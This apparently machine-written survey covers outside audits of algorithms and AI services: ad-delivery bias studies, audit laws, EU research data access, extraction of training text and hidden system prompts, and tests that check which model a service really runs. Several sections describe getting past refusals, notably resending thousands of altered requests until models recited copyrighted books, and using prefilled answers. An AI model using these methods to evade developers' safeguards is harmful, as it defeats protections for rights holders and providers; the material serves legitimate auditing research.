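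The researchers gave the adverts in each comparison the same target audience, so the advertiser's targeting choices could not explain differences in who saw them. To measure the effect of budget, they ran one advert with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% men at the lowest budgets and under 45% men at the highest, because other advertisers were bidding more for women. In later experiments they kept the budget constant and ran the adverts they were comparing at the same time, so that all of them competed against the same bids.

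The audiences still differed widely by gender. The audience was over 75% men for a bodybuilding advert and over 90% women for a cosmetics advert. When Ali and colleagues removed the text and pictures and left only the links, the audiences were 48% and 40% men, respectively. Restoring only the pictures brought back nearly all of the difference.

The skew was present from the start, which suggests that Facebook's system did not learn it from men clicking on the bodybuilding picture. When the researchers swapped the two pictures after about six and a half hours, the proportions of men and women reversed within an hour, with no significant change in how often either sex clicked.

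In one experiment, researchers made the pictures in Facebook adverts 98% transparent, so people saw a white square but the file still contained the image data. Across all US users, adverts with an invisible, stereotypically masculine picture reached an audience that was about 58% men, compared with 44% for adverts with a stereotypically feminine one. Users couldn't react to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software was almost certainly classifying the pictures automatically and using the results to choose the audience.

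Facebook doesn't report the race of the people who see an advert, so Ali and colleagues had to infer it. They used North Carolina's public voter records, which list race, to make an audience of about 900,000 white voters from one set of regions and 892,000 black voters from another. Facebook reported each viewer's region, which indicated their race. About a tenth of the adverts reached people outside these regions, whose race the researchers could not infer.

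They then placed adverts for eleven kinds of job, with five different pictures for each. The audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% black for taxi driver jobs. For housing adverts, the audience ranged from as little as 51% black to over 72%. A neutral advert that ran alongside them also had an audience close to 72% black, so the sign of a skew is the gap between the housing adverts. The researchers ran each housing advert a second time with the regions swapped, so that local tastes in housing would not look like an effect of race.

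The study was strong evidence against Facebook's defence, but it covered only the researchers' own adverts. They acknowledged that it could not show how Facebook delivered housing or job adverts in general, and only Facebook had those delivery records.

### The Meta settlement

In June 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, settled a housing discrimination case with the US Justice Department. It agreed to build a system that compares the people who have seen a housing advert with everyone eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery to bring the two groups closer together. By the end of 2023, the proportions of men and women in the two groups had to differ by no more than ten percentage points for 91.7% of the adverts covered. For race, which Meta estimates, the target was 81.0% of adverts. The consultancy Guidehouse checked the results as an independent reviewer.

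Outsiders could not have checked those percentages, because only Meta knows who was eligible to see each advert and who saw it. But they could still examine what the targets meant in practice. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, bought adverts as ordinary customers and found that the new system reduced the differences, but that the same budget reached fewer people.

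They also criticised the settlement's measure for counting how often people saw an advert instead of how many people saw it. Meta could also meet the target by showing housing adverts to fewer people in the favoured group, without showing them to anyone new. The reviewer's data could confirm that Meta met the agreed numbers, and outside tests helped to answer the separate question of whether those numbers represented better access to housing.

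### New York City's hiring law

New York City has tried to make companies commission audits and publish the results. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers that rely heavily on software to choose candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If the software selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio.

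For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. The other employers may have broken the law, used no such software, or decided that theirs played too small a part in hiring to be covered. Employers make that judgement themselves, and an outsider can't check it by looking at a website. Sending paired CVs would not help much either, because the sender can't tell from a rejection whether software or a recruiter made the decision.

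The city's enforcement did little to resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

### The 2020 election experiments

Researchers who work with a platform can get far more data than outsiders, but they still depend on the company to keep its system stable. During the 2020 US election, Meta let academics run experiments on consenting users. In one experiment, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for a random group of users for three months. These users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes hardly changed.

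Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking during the experiment to limit misinformation around the election. The experiment therefore compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the ranked one. Random assignment made the comparison fair for those months. But it could not establish that Meta's ordinary ranking reduces exposure to untrustworthy sources, though a casual reader might have read the result that way.

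Guess and colleagues defended their conclusions, and Meta had announced some of the emergency measures at the time. *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* still cites the collaboration as an example of how undisclosed changes to an algorithm can bias research done through a platform. An auditor who measures a chatbot's refusal rate over several weeks faces the same problem, and usually has no one at the company to ask about changes.

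### The EU's right of access to data

Researchers have also lost some of the access they used to have. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) notes that Twitter, now X, withdrew its free data service for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle the next year. The European Union's Digital Services Act is meant to restore access and could give outsiders records similar to those O'Neil's auditing firm gets from companies.

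Article 40 covers platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. It gives researchers two routes to data, which the European Commission (2025) describes in its guidance. Under paragraph 12, researchers at universities or non-profit organisations can get data that is already publicly visible on the platform. Under paragraph 4, researchers can apply for non-public data to study "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or to children. A national regulator vets these applications, and for most large platforms this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. Its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* explains that the data must be limited in scope and necessary for the research.

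Even the public route has worked poorly. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025), which drew on 180 survey responses and 19 interviews with researchers, found that most of those who had applied had been rejected or heard nothing. Democracy Reporting International (2025) found that some platforms offer a programming interface, while others offer a secure research environment or permission to scrape, and that these options vary greatly in usability. The Commission has started to enforce the rules and has fined X. According to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026), it accepted X's compliance plan in July 2026 and gave the company six months to carry it out.

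Researchers could apply for non-public data from 28 October 2025. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, describe how their team applied that day for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for reported content, TikTok's internal moderation guidelines, and public posts that its research tool did not deliver reliably. In February 2026 the Irish regulator rejected the application on five of seven counts.

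One reason was that Goanta and Iamnitchi had not proved they were researchers. They worked full time at two Dutch universities, but their supporting documents were not in one of the Irish regulator's official languages. The regulator also wanted more evidence of data security and independence from commercial interests, and a better justification for the data and time periods they had requested. They concluded that they had treated a legal procedure like a grant application, and that future applicants need help from their university's lawyers and security staff from the start. They did not think the strictness was unreasonable, given how sensitive the data is.

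The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) counted 49 applications for data under the EU's Digital Services Act by 19 May. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports from a conference talk in September that regulators had still not approved any. Researchers and platforms may also disagree about what researchers can request. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that the Act never defines "data", and that platforms prefer to read it as ready-made sets of aggregated numbers. Researchers have also asked for the results of the tests that platforms constantly run on their own features, which would often be more useful.

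This procedure now matters for AI models too. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of services covered (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). *Brussels places ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act* (Kitson, 2026) reports that ChatGPT has 159 million monthly users. The Commission classified it as a very large search engine because the Act has no category for AI systems. OpenAI will have to give researchers access to data, undergo independent audits and explain its algorithms to regulators, and it risks fines of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. A researcher could in principle ask for records of how often ChatGPT refuses certain requests. But OpenAI might argue that some of those records are unrelated to search, and the researcher's request would have to concern a systemic risk in the EU.

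### What carries over to AI safety claims

Paired tests work well for safety claims about equal treatment. If a developer says its safeguards are equally strict in every language, an auditor can send the same requests in English and Swahili and compare the refusals. Comparing declared and unconnected accounts is also a paired test. Ali and colleagues' method of eliminating explanations one at a time is useful too. Their invisible pictures worked because software could read them and people couldn't. Similarly, an auditor who wants to know whether a filter or the model itself refused a request could look for an input that only one of the two can interpret, though finding one may be hard without knowing how the developer built the system.

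Safety failures are often much rarer than the differences that fairness auditors measure. On a sample of 50 photographs from each group, IBM's service would have been wrong about roughly 17 darker-skinned women and probably none of the lighter-skinned men. A sample that small would almost certainly not include a failure that occurs once in 10,000 prompts.

Attackers make the difference larger. Discrimination harms people who use a service in the normal way, so an average over normal users is a sensible measure of it. But someone seeking help with a weapon may well rewrite a prompt 500 times and needs only one attempt to work, so the average refusal rate is a poor measure of their chances of success.

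Safety auditors also need a grader to decide whether an answer is dangerous. A paired test avoids such judgements because the finding is the unequal treatment of equal applicants, and in Gender Shades the correct answers were easy to establish.

Publicity may also do less for safety than for fairness. The companies named in Gender Shades could improve their services for darker-skinned women as a group, for example by training on more photographs of them. But a developer that blocks a published jailbreak may leave many similar ones working, and publishing the jailbreak helps attackers until it is blocked.

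The Meta settlement is a plausible model for checking claims about how often something happens in real use, such as Anthropic's statement that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions. A reviewer with access to the logs could recalculate the figure, and outsiders could examine whether it measures anything useful. The logs, like O'Neil's records, would be less help with a claim about attacks nobody has tried yet.

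## Extracting hidden information from deployed models

Extraction means getting a model to reveal information that its developer has not published. An auditor can sometimes settle a question this way with one output, whereas fairness auditors rely on hundreds of comparisons. Suppose a developer says that it removed a certain hazardous paper from its training data. If the model writes out a page of that paper word for word, the claim is almost certainly false. The auditor doesn't have to estimate a failure rate or have a grader decide whether the answer was harmful.

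### Why a long match is strong evidence

A model that reproduces a known text learned it in training, copied it from somewhere during the conversation, or produced the same words by chance. A long match rules out chance. If a model that had never seen a book could still guess each next word correctly half the time, it would match five words in a row about once in 32 tries, and 37 words in a row about once in 137 billion.

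Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, chose this length by comparing news articles with training data compiled before the articles appeared. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and doubled that figure to be safe.

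The argument is weaker for predictable text. If a model had a 90% chance of guessing each word of a standard legal notice it had never seen, it would match 37 words in a row about one time in 50. Nasr and colleagues therefore ignored repetitive strings such as lists of numbers.

The matching words can also come from the prompt, which may quote the passage or, less obviously, summarize it in enough detail to supply most of its distinctive words. An assistant with web search could copy the text from the web, so an auditor should use an interface without search.

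A negative control helps detect these problems. The auditor runs the same procedure on a text that the developer could not have trained on, such as a book published after training ended. Any matches with that book must have a cause other than training on it.

Even a sound match does not show how the text got into the training data. A famous passage may appear on thousands of websites, so a model that reproduces it may not have learned it from a copy of the book.

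### Recovering training text

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of verbatim training passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including some that appeared in only one training document. They had to check by hand whether each passage existed online. Nasr and colleagues automated this step by comparing outputs with nine terabytes of public web text.

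When Nasr and colleagues first tested the model behind ChatGPT, it seemed to have memorised almost nothing. They then found a way to prompt it that made it stop responding like a chatbot and produce memorised text 150 times as often. With $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 training examples. An auditor who stopped after the first test would have wrongly supported a claim that the model did not memorise its training data.

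In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the plain request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a program to send up to 10,000 altered versions of the request until one worked. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words as recovered text.

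Their results for the first Harry Potter book were:

| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of continuing the text | Altered requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 | none |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 | none |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 | 5,179 |

The table can't be used to rank the models, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each. Harry Potter was also unusually easy to extract. They tried to extract thirteen books, mostly ones that an open model was known to have memorised, and most attempts recovered 10% of the book or less. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly all of four books, two of which are still in copyright in the United States.

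The evidence that the models had memorised these passages is very strong. The passages are far longer than 37 words, and the researchers supplied no text from the book after the opening. As a negative control, they used a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models could continue its opening.

OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that "the models do not store copies of the information that they learn from" (quoted in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026). Google told the office the same year that the model itself contains no copy of the training data. On an ordinary reading, the book experiments refute both statements for the models and passages tested, because a model can't produce thousands of words of a novel from its opening line unless it holds them in some form.

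OpenAI also told the office that its models consist of numbers. Whether numbers that can regenerate a book count as a "copy" is partly a legal question. A German court has ruled that they can count as one, and OpenAI is appealing. The High Court in London found that the image generator Stable Diffusion does not store its training data, though Liu and colleagues think evidence of memorisation might have changed the outcome.

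AI companies have also defended themselves in court by citing safeguards that block verbatim reproduction. A claim that these safeguards always work would be false for all four models. The narrower claim that they stop a plain request would be false for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 but consistent with how Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 responded. Ahmed and colleagues told the four developers about their method in September 2025, and it still worked on some of the systems three months later. The researchers did not test models released since then.

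### A dispute over short matches

Liu and colleagues used fine-tuning, which OpenAI and Google sell as a service, to train GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 books that were not in the fine-tuning data, and reported that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had produced no matching passage longer than 26 words.

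A. Feder Cooper, who co-led the study of commercial models, disputes that figure in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026). Cooper points out that Liu and colleagues counted any run of five matching words and pooled the matches from 100 attempts at every passage. The summaries also gave the models the characters, the events and their order. Liu and colleagues excluded five-word runs that appeared in the summary, but a model could still rebuild a sentence from shorter pieces. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, reported coverage was between 20% and 51%, although no single answer matched more than 20 consecutive words of the target passage.

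A revised version of the study reports a control that compares each book with text the models wrote from summaries of unrelated books. The average score was 11%, compared with 35% to 49% in the main experiments. The control gives some idea of how many matches arise by chance, but it can't measure how much a book's own summary revealed, because it used summaries of other books.

The revised study also reports how long the matches were, which is more useful. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on Haruki Murakami's novels and tested them on other authors, matches covered 48.5% of a book on average. But only 5.6% of the matched words were in passages of at least 50 words, and counting only those passages lowers average coverage to roughly 3%. Coverage remains high for a few books. For example, GPT-4o's passages of that length covered 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

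The 85–90% figure is therefore poor evidence that anyone can extract most of a book this way. Cooper accepts the broader point that fine-tuning can bring out text a chatbot would not otherwise produce. The experiment was also expensive (Cooper estimates at least $11,500 for GPT-4o alone), and writing the summaries required a copy of every book.

### Recovering part of a model

Outsiders have also used a model's outputs to work out facts about how it is built. A language model's last layer turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. If the list contains 1,024 numbers, every set of scores is a weighted sum of the same 1,024 patterns, even if the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. Someone who collects enough sets of scores will find that each new set is a weighted sum of earlier ones. The number of sets collected before this happens gives the length of the list,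 called the hidden dimension.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) spent under $20 to recover the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, which had hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000.

This work shows that outputs can sometimes verify a technical statement, not just refute one. If OpenAI had published a hidden dimension for ada, an outsider could have confirmed it. The result also matters for claims that a model's weights are secure, because a customer could recover one layer of these models through the ordinary interface. But one layer is not enough to run the model, and the method needs information about the scores that many services don't provide.

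### Recovering hidden instructions

Most AI products give the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user doesn't see. Anthropic publishes system prompts for its Claude models, and other people have posted what they say are the full versions. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) compared the published and leaked prompts for five models.

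The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. A simple program that sorted the text by topic assigned 34.5% of the published prompts to safety policy but only 8.9% of the leaked ones. Most of the extra text told the model how to use its tools. The leaked prompts still contain more words on safety, roughly 1,800 against 1,100, so the difference in percentages doesn't show that Anthropic's public version exaggerates how much it tells the model about safety. The percentages and safety word counts are approximate because the program sorted only 35 of 48 sample paragraphs correctly.

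If the leaks are genuine, they refute any claim that the published prompts are complete. But they are much weaker evidence than the passages from Harry Potter, because outsiders have no complete original to compare them with. The leaked prompt contained 76% to 94% of the published prompt's five-word sequences for four of the five models, but only 38% for Sonnet 4.6. Even a high overlap proves little about the other 17,000 words, because a forger could have copied the published part.

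In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report recovering hidden prompts from 41 commercial models. They mostly judged success by whether repeated attempts agreed, and checked only one prompt against the original software. A model can invent much the same prompt each time, so agreement is not enough to show that a prompt is real. To use a recovered prompt as evidence, an auditor needs the developer's confirmation or a copy from the software itself.

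### What a failed extraction means

Failing to extract a text doesn't show that the model hasn't memorised it. In the main book experiments, GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter. Ahmed and colleagues recovered more of the text when they started again from the opening of each chapter and repeated refused requests. GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later complied with an identical one.

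One older novel, *The Duchess War*, failed at the first step on all four models, as the negative control did. Yet it appears in Books3, a collection of pirated books that developers have widely used for training. The models may have trained on it without memorising it, or memorised it without reproducing it in the experiment. The experiment can't distinguish either case from one in which the models never trained on the book.

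Training a model to behave as a chatbot can also hide what it has memorised. Liu and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-405B, an open model that Meta released in versions from before and after such training. By their disputed measure, the earlier version reproduced as much as 92% of a book. The chatbot version scored between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning it on Murakami's writing raised its scores to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The exact percentages are unreliable, but an auditor who tested only the chatbot version would have greatly underestimated what the model could reproduce.

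### Tests of whether a model trained on a text

When a model doesn't reproduce a text, an auditor can look for subtler signs that the text was in its training data. A membership test usually checks whether the model assigns the text a higher probability than expected for text it wasn't trained on. These tests can give an auditor a reason to investigate, but they don't prove that the developer used the text.

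One reason membership inference tests can be wrong is that models respond similarly to their training data and to data that closely resembles it. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the tests often wrongly flag examples similar to ones in the training data. A developer accused in court could demonstrate this to discredit the auditor.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) makes a more basic objection. To prove that a developer trained a model on a particular text, an auditor would have to show that the test rarely gives a positive result when the text was not used. This would require the same model trained without that text, which outsiders don't have and which would be far too expensive to train.

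Zhang and colleagues accept extraction as proof that a model was trained on a text. They also suggest that authors who plan ahead watermark their texts or add a canary, a random string that appears nowhere else. Suppose an author picks one string at random from 1,000 and publishes it on a web page. If a model wasn't trained on that page, there is only a one in 1,000 chance that it will rank the published string as the most likely of the thousand and lead to a false accusation. This doesn't help with texts that are already online without a canary.

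Auditors of capability claims face a related problem called contamination. If a model trained on the questions in a public test, its score may overstate its ability. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) presents a contamination test that needs only text outputs. The tester gives a model the beginning of a document and asks for the next token, then repeats the request with similar documents added to the prompt. The added documents help the model predict unfamiliar text, but they help less with text it has memorised and can even make a correct prediction wrong.

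On 11 open models with known training data, the method gave a collection the model was trained on a higher contamination score than one it wasn't about 95% of the time, compared with 56% to 73% for earlier query-only methods. All the collections outside the training data were newer than the models, so part of the success may come from differences between old and new text.

The method did not work well on five leading commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 usually replied as assistants instead of continuing the document, and gave the right token only about 1% of the time. Kimi-K2.6, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro continued the text, but scored about the same on older material as on material from 2026.

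None of the five models scored higher on MMLU, a widely used public test, than on the new material. This result doesn't rule out training on MMLU, because strong models already predict much of such text correctly, which leaves few tokens for the added documents to change. The detection method therefore becomes less sensitive as models improve. Lau and colleagues conclude that evidence from queries alone can't prove that a developer used specific data in training.

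### How services have closed their interfaces

Many of these methods depend on features that developers have been removing. Lau and colleagues report that major providers increasingly restrict or disable output probabilities. Some have also stopped letting customers prefill answers on their newer models.

Developers have good reasons for these restrictions. Carlini and colleagues used output scores to help recover part of OpenAI's models, and an attacker can use a prefilled answer to get a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. But the restrictions also keep these tools from auditors. Most older contamination tests need output probabilities, so they no longer work on many leading services. Lau and colleagues' test doesn't need probabilities, but it does need prefilled answers, and they didn't test it on any models from OpenAI or Google.

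Losing access to prefilling and output probabilities also affects tests for dangerous behaviour. Prefilling answers in bulk was among the best tools in AuditBench, and Anthropic's method for forecasting rare failures needs far more queries when output probabilities are unavailable.

Output filters can also prevent extraction while leaving the memorised text in the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes returned an empty answer with a notice that it had stopped to avoid reciting a source, and Liu and colleagues found that the notice named the book. The notice suggests that the model had begun to reproduce the text, which is useful evidence for an outsider. If Google replaced the notice with an ordinary refusal, the filter would protect the book equally well, but an auditor could no longer tell that it had stopped a recitation.

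## Testing whether the advertised model is the one that answers

All audit results, including those from extraction, describe the system that produced the outputs. If a model recites a novel, the auditor has learned something about the model that answered that day, which may not be the advertised one.

An AI service consists of a model's weights, the hidden instructions it receives, the settings for choosing words, the filters around it and sometimes a router that picks which of several models handles each message. The company can change any of these without notice. Suppose an auditor finds in March that a chatbot refuses 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests. If the company rewrites the hidden instructions in April, the 99% refusal rate is for a system that is no longer available.

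### The Llama 4 leaderboard score

When Meta released its open model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In its launch statement, Meta credited the score to "an experimental chat version". LMArena later said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised this version to appeal to voters. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduces both statements.

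The Decoder (2025) reports that in the roughly 2,000 comparisons LMArena released, the experimental version gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. LMArena then added the downloadable version, which The Decoder found in 32nd place on 12 April. The score differences between models were often small, so the low rank doesn't mean that the downloadable version was much worse. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, LMArena did not forbid customised versions, and Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the model's name. But readers were not told that the result didn't apply to the downloadable version.

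Because Meta had published the weights, LMArena could settle the question by putting the released version through the same contest. The leaderboard measures popularity, but a safety score would mislead people in the same way if a developer earned it with one version and released another.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a router in ChatGPT that could switch models mid-conversation. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the router moved single messages on "sensitive and emotional topics" to a reasoning model or GPT-5 (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. Otherwise, as The Decoder notes, the switch was not obvious. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that users could not turn the routing off. OpenAI later showed a "Used GPT-5" note under rerouted replies,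 according to a post in the forum thread *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025).

In February 2026, a user of GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI programming model, posted a log in the Hacker News thread *Ask HN* that recorded the older GPT-5.2 as the model that had answered. According to a statement quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI was rerouting users whose activity looked like suspicious cybersecurity work, and it planned to add notices.

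Both routers reacted to the kinds of prompt safety auditors are most likely to send. An auditor testing how GPT-4o treats a user in distress could have collected GPT-5's answers without realising it.

Services also change by accident. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 2025) says that one fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, 0.8% of them at first and 16% at the peak. Anthropic admitted taking too long to notice the problems, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

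The weights can also stay the same while the product changes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026, each affecting different users at different times. Two careful auditors testing Claude Code in the same week could have reported different results. An auditor who tested the model through Anthropic's API would have seen no change.

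### Comparing two sets of answers

To check which model is answering, an auditor can compare the service's answers with a reference's answers to the same prompts. The reference is a trusted copy or recorded profile of the model that the service claims to run. Answers vary by chance, so some differences will appear even if the two models are identical. The auditor therefore uses a two-sample test to check whether the service's answers differ from the reference's by more than the reference's answers differ from one another.

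Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a version that needs only text outputs. The auditor collects about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from both models, lines up pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they match. The test then calculates a distance between the two models:

distance = (average match between two reference answers) + (average match between two service answers) − 2 × (average match between one of each)

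Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions out of 50 on average, two service answers also match at 12, but a reference answer and a service answer match at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both sets came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

Gao and colleagues drew both sets of answers from the reference model 1,000 times to find out how large a distance chance alone can produce. They flagged a service only if its distance exceeded 95% of those distances, which sets the false alarm rate at 5%. An auditor who can't query the reference model that often can instead shuffle the collected answers between the two sets and recalculate the distance.

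The test's detection power is the share of altered models that it flags. Its median power was 77.4% against models that Gao and colleagues had watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern in their wording) or quantised (stored with less precise weights to save money). The test also detected further training more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This is encouraging for safety auditors because it suggests that retraining a model for one purpose tends to cause detectable changes in its other output.

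In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (particular models offered by particular companies) at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models. They flagged 11 as different from Meta's originals, and each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. At the time, only two of the nine companies disclosed any change that could affect the answers. A large distance did not always mean worse answers. On a programming test, distance explained only about 39% of the variation in how much accuracy differed.

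### Sending each prompt only once

Asking the same question ten times looks unlike ordinary use, so a dishonest provider could recognise the test and send those prompts to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by sending each of 100 ordinary user prompts to the service once. The researchers run the reference model on their own computer and have it answer each prompt 100 times.

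They then use the reference model to score how surprising the words in each answer are. If the service's answer is more surprising than 73 of the 100 reference answers, its rank is 0.73. When the service runs the reference model, every rank from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so the ranks from 100 prompts should spread out evenly. A different model's answers tend to score as too surprising or too predictable, which makes the ranks bunch together.

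This test was good at detecting some changes that matter for safety. When Zhu and colleagues added hidden instructions meant to make a model ignore its restrictions, the test detected them 86% to 90% of the time, averaged over every possible share of affected traffic. It also detected training on harmful examples within the first pass through the training data. But for two of three models, it flagged copies quantised to 8 bits about as often as it would flag an unaltered copy.

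Even a powerful test can produce many false accusations if most providers are honest. Zhu and colleagues tested an unaltered copy of Llama-3.2-3B on a different type of processor, and the test flagged it in 9.4% of trials. It flagged the version sold by the cloud company Nebius in 96.2%. Suppose 100 companies sell this model, and ten of them serve a version as different from the original as Nebius's. The test would flag all or nearly all of those ten, but also about eight of the 90 honest companies, so nearly half of its flags would be false. If the auditor repeated the test with fresh prompts and accused only the companies flagged twice, it would accuse about nine of the ten and about one honest company.

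Repeating the test doesn't help when a harmless difference triggers a flag every time. Zhu and colleagues found that Gao and colleagues' test flagged Hugging Face's version of a Mistral model in every trial because the service left out a space at the start of each answer. After they restored the space, the test flagged the model in 21% of trials.

### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

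Zhu and colleagues' method needs a copy of the weights, so it can't check a company that resells access to a closed model such as Claude. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the developer's official service as the reference and identifies a model by its answers to obscure factual questions.

Most models answer questions about common facts correctly, and a single model often gives inconsistent answers about very obscure ones. Some questions between these extremes can help identify a model because it answers them the same way almost every time, while other models often answer differently. For example, GPT-5.4 consistently says that the chemical hexamethyldisilazane boils at 126 °C. The answer doesn't have to be right, since a consistent mistake identifies a model just as well. In an experiment with four models, each gave its recorded answer to the questions chosen for it 84%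 to 93% of the time, while the other models gave that answer 44% to 79% of the time.

To build a fingerprint, Fang and colleagues ask the official service to propose facts, then ask it about each one several times with different settings. They keep the questions that always get the same answer and usually drop any that a cheap model answers the same way. Next they ask everything again to measure how often the official service disagrees with itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disagreed with itself on about three of 224 questions, or 1.3%. Because an estimate based on three mismatches is imprecise, they assume the true rate could be as high as the upper 99% confidence bound, about 4.4%. At that rate, 16 or more mismatches would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so they flag a reseller whose answers differ on that many questions.

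Fang and colleagues tested the method on 16 commercial models by presenting each as each of the others in turn. The method detected all 155 substitutions in which the model served was cheaper than the one advertised or in the same price range, but missed 13 of the 85 in which it was more expensive. It flagged none of the 16 honest controls, nor any of 28 more in September 2026. If those 44 tests were independent, the zero-failure bound on the false alarm rate is about 6.6%, so the method could still wrongly flag a few honest resellers in every hundred.

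In the field, the test flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six resale platforms. On one platform, the model sold as Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer to 43.8% of the questions. Across all eleven platforms they audited, Fang and colleagues flagged 12 of 42 endpoints. Ten of the 12 claimed to be Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two most expensive models. Seven platforms sold Opus at two prices, and five of the cheaper versions failed, compared with one of the more expensive ones. One would expect this if some resellers were substituting cheaper models to save money, but the test can't establish the cause of a mismatch.

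An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, not counting the cost of building the fingerprint. Building reusable fingerprints for six other leading models cost $7.07 in total.

The method tolerates changes that resellers often make for legitimate reasons. Fang and colleagues varied the service's instructions and settings in 30 tests, and the method gave no false alarms, while Gao and colleagues' test gave 29. The method also accepted all nine quantised copies. This tolerance suits a customer checking whether a reseller is providing Claude, but it is less useful to a safety auditor, because hidden instructions can change what a model refuses without changing its answers about boiling points. Gao and colleagues' test would suit that auditor better, because it gave its 29 alarms when the model's answers had changed.

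### When there is no trusted reference

These tests catch resellers because the auditor can compare them with a trustworthy reference, such as the Llama weights Meta published or Anthropic's official service for Claude. An auditor has no such reference for a closed developer's own service. If OpenAI replaced Astra with a weaker model everywhere without saying so, an auditor who built a fingerprint afterwards would record the weaker model's answers, and the official service would match them.

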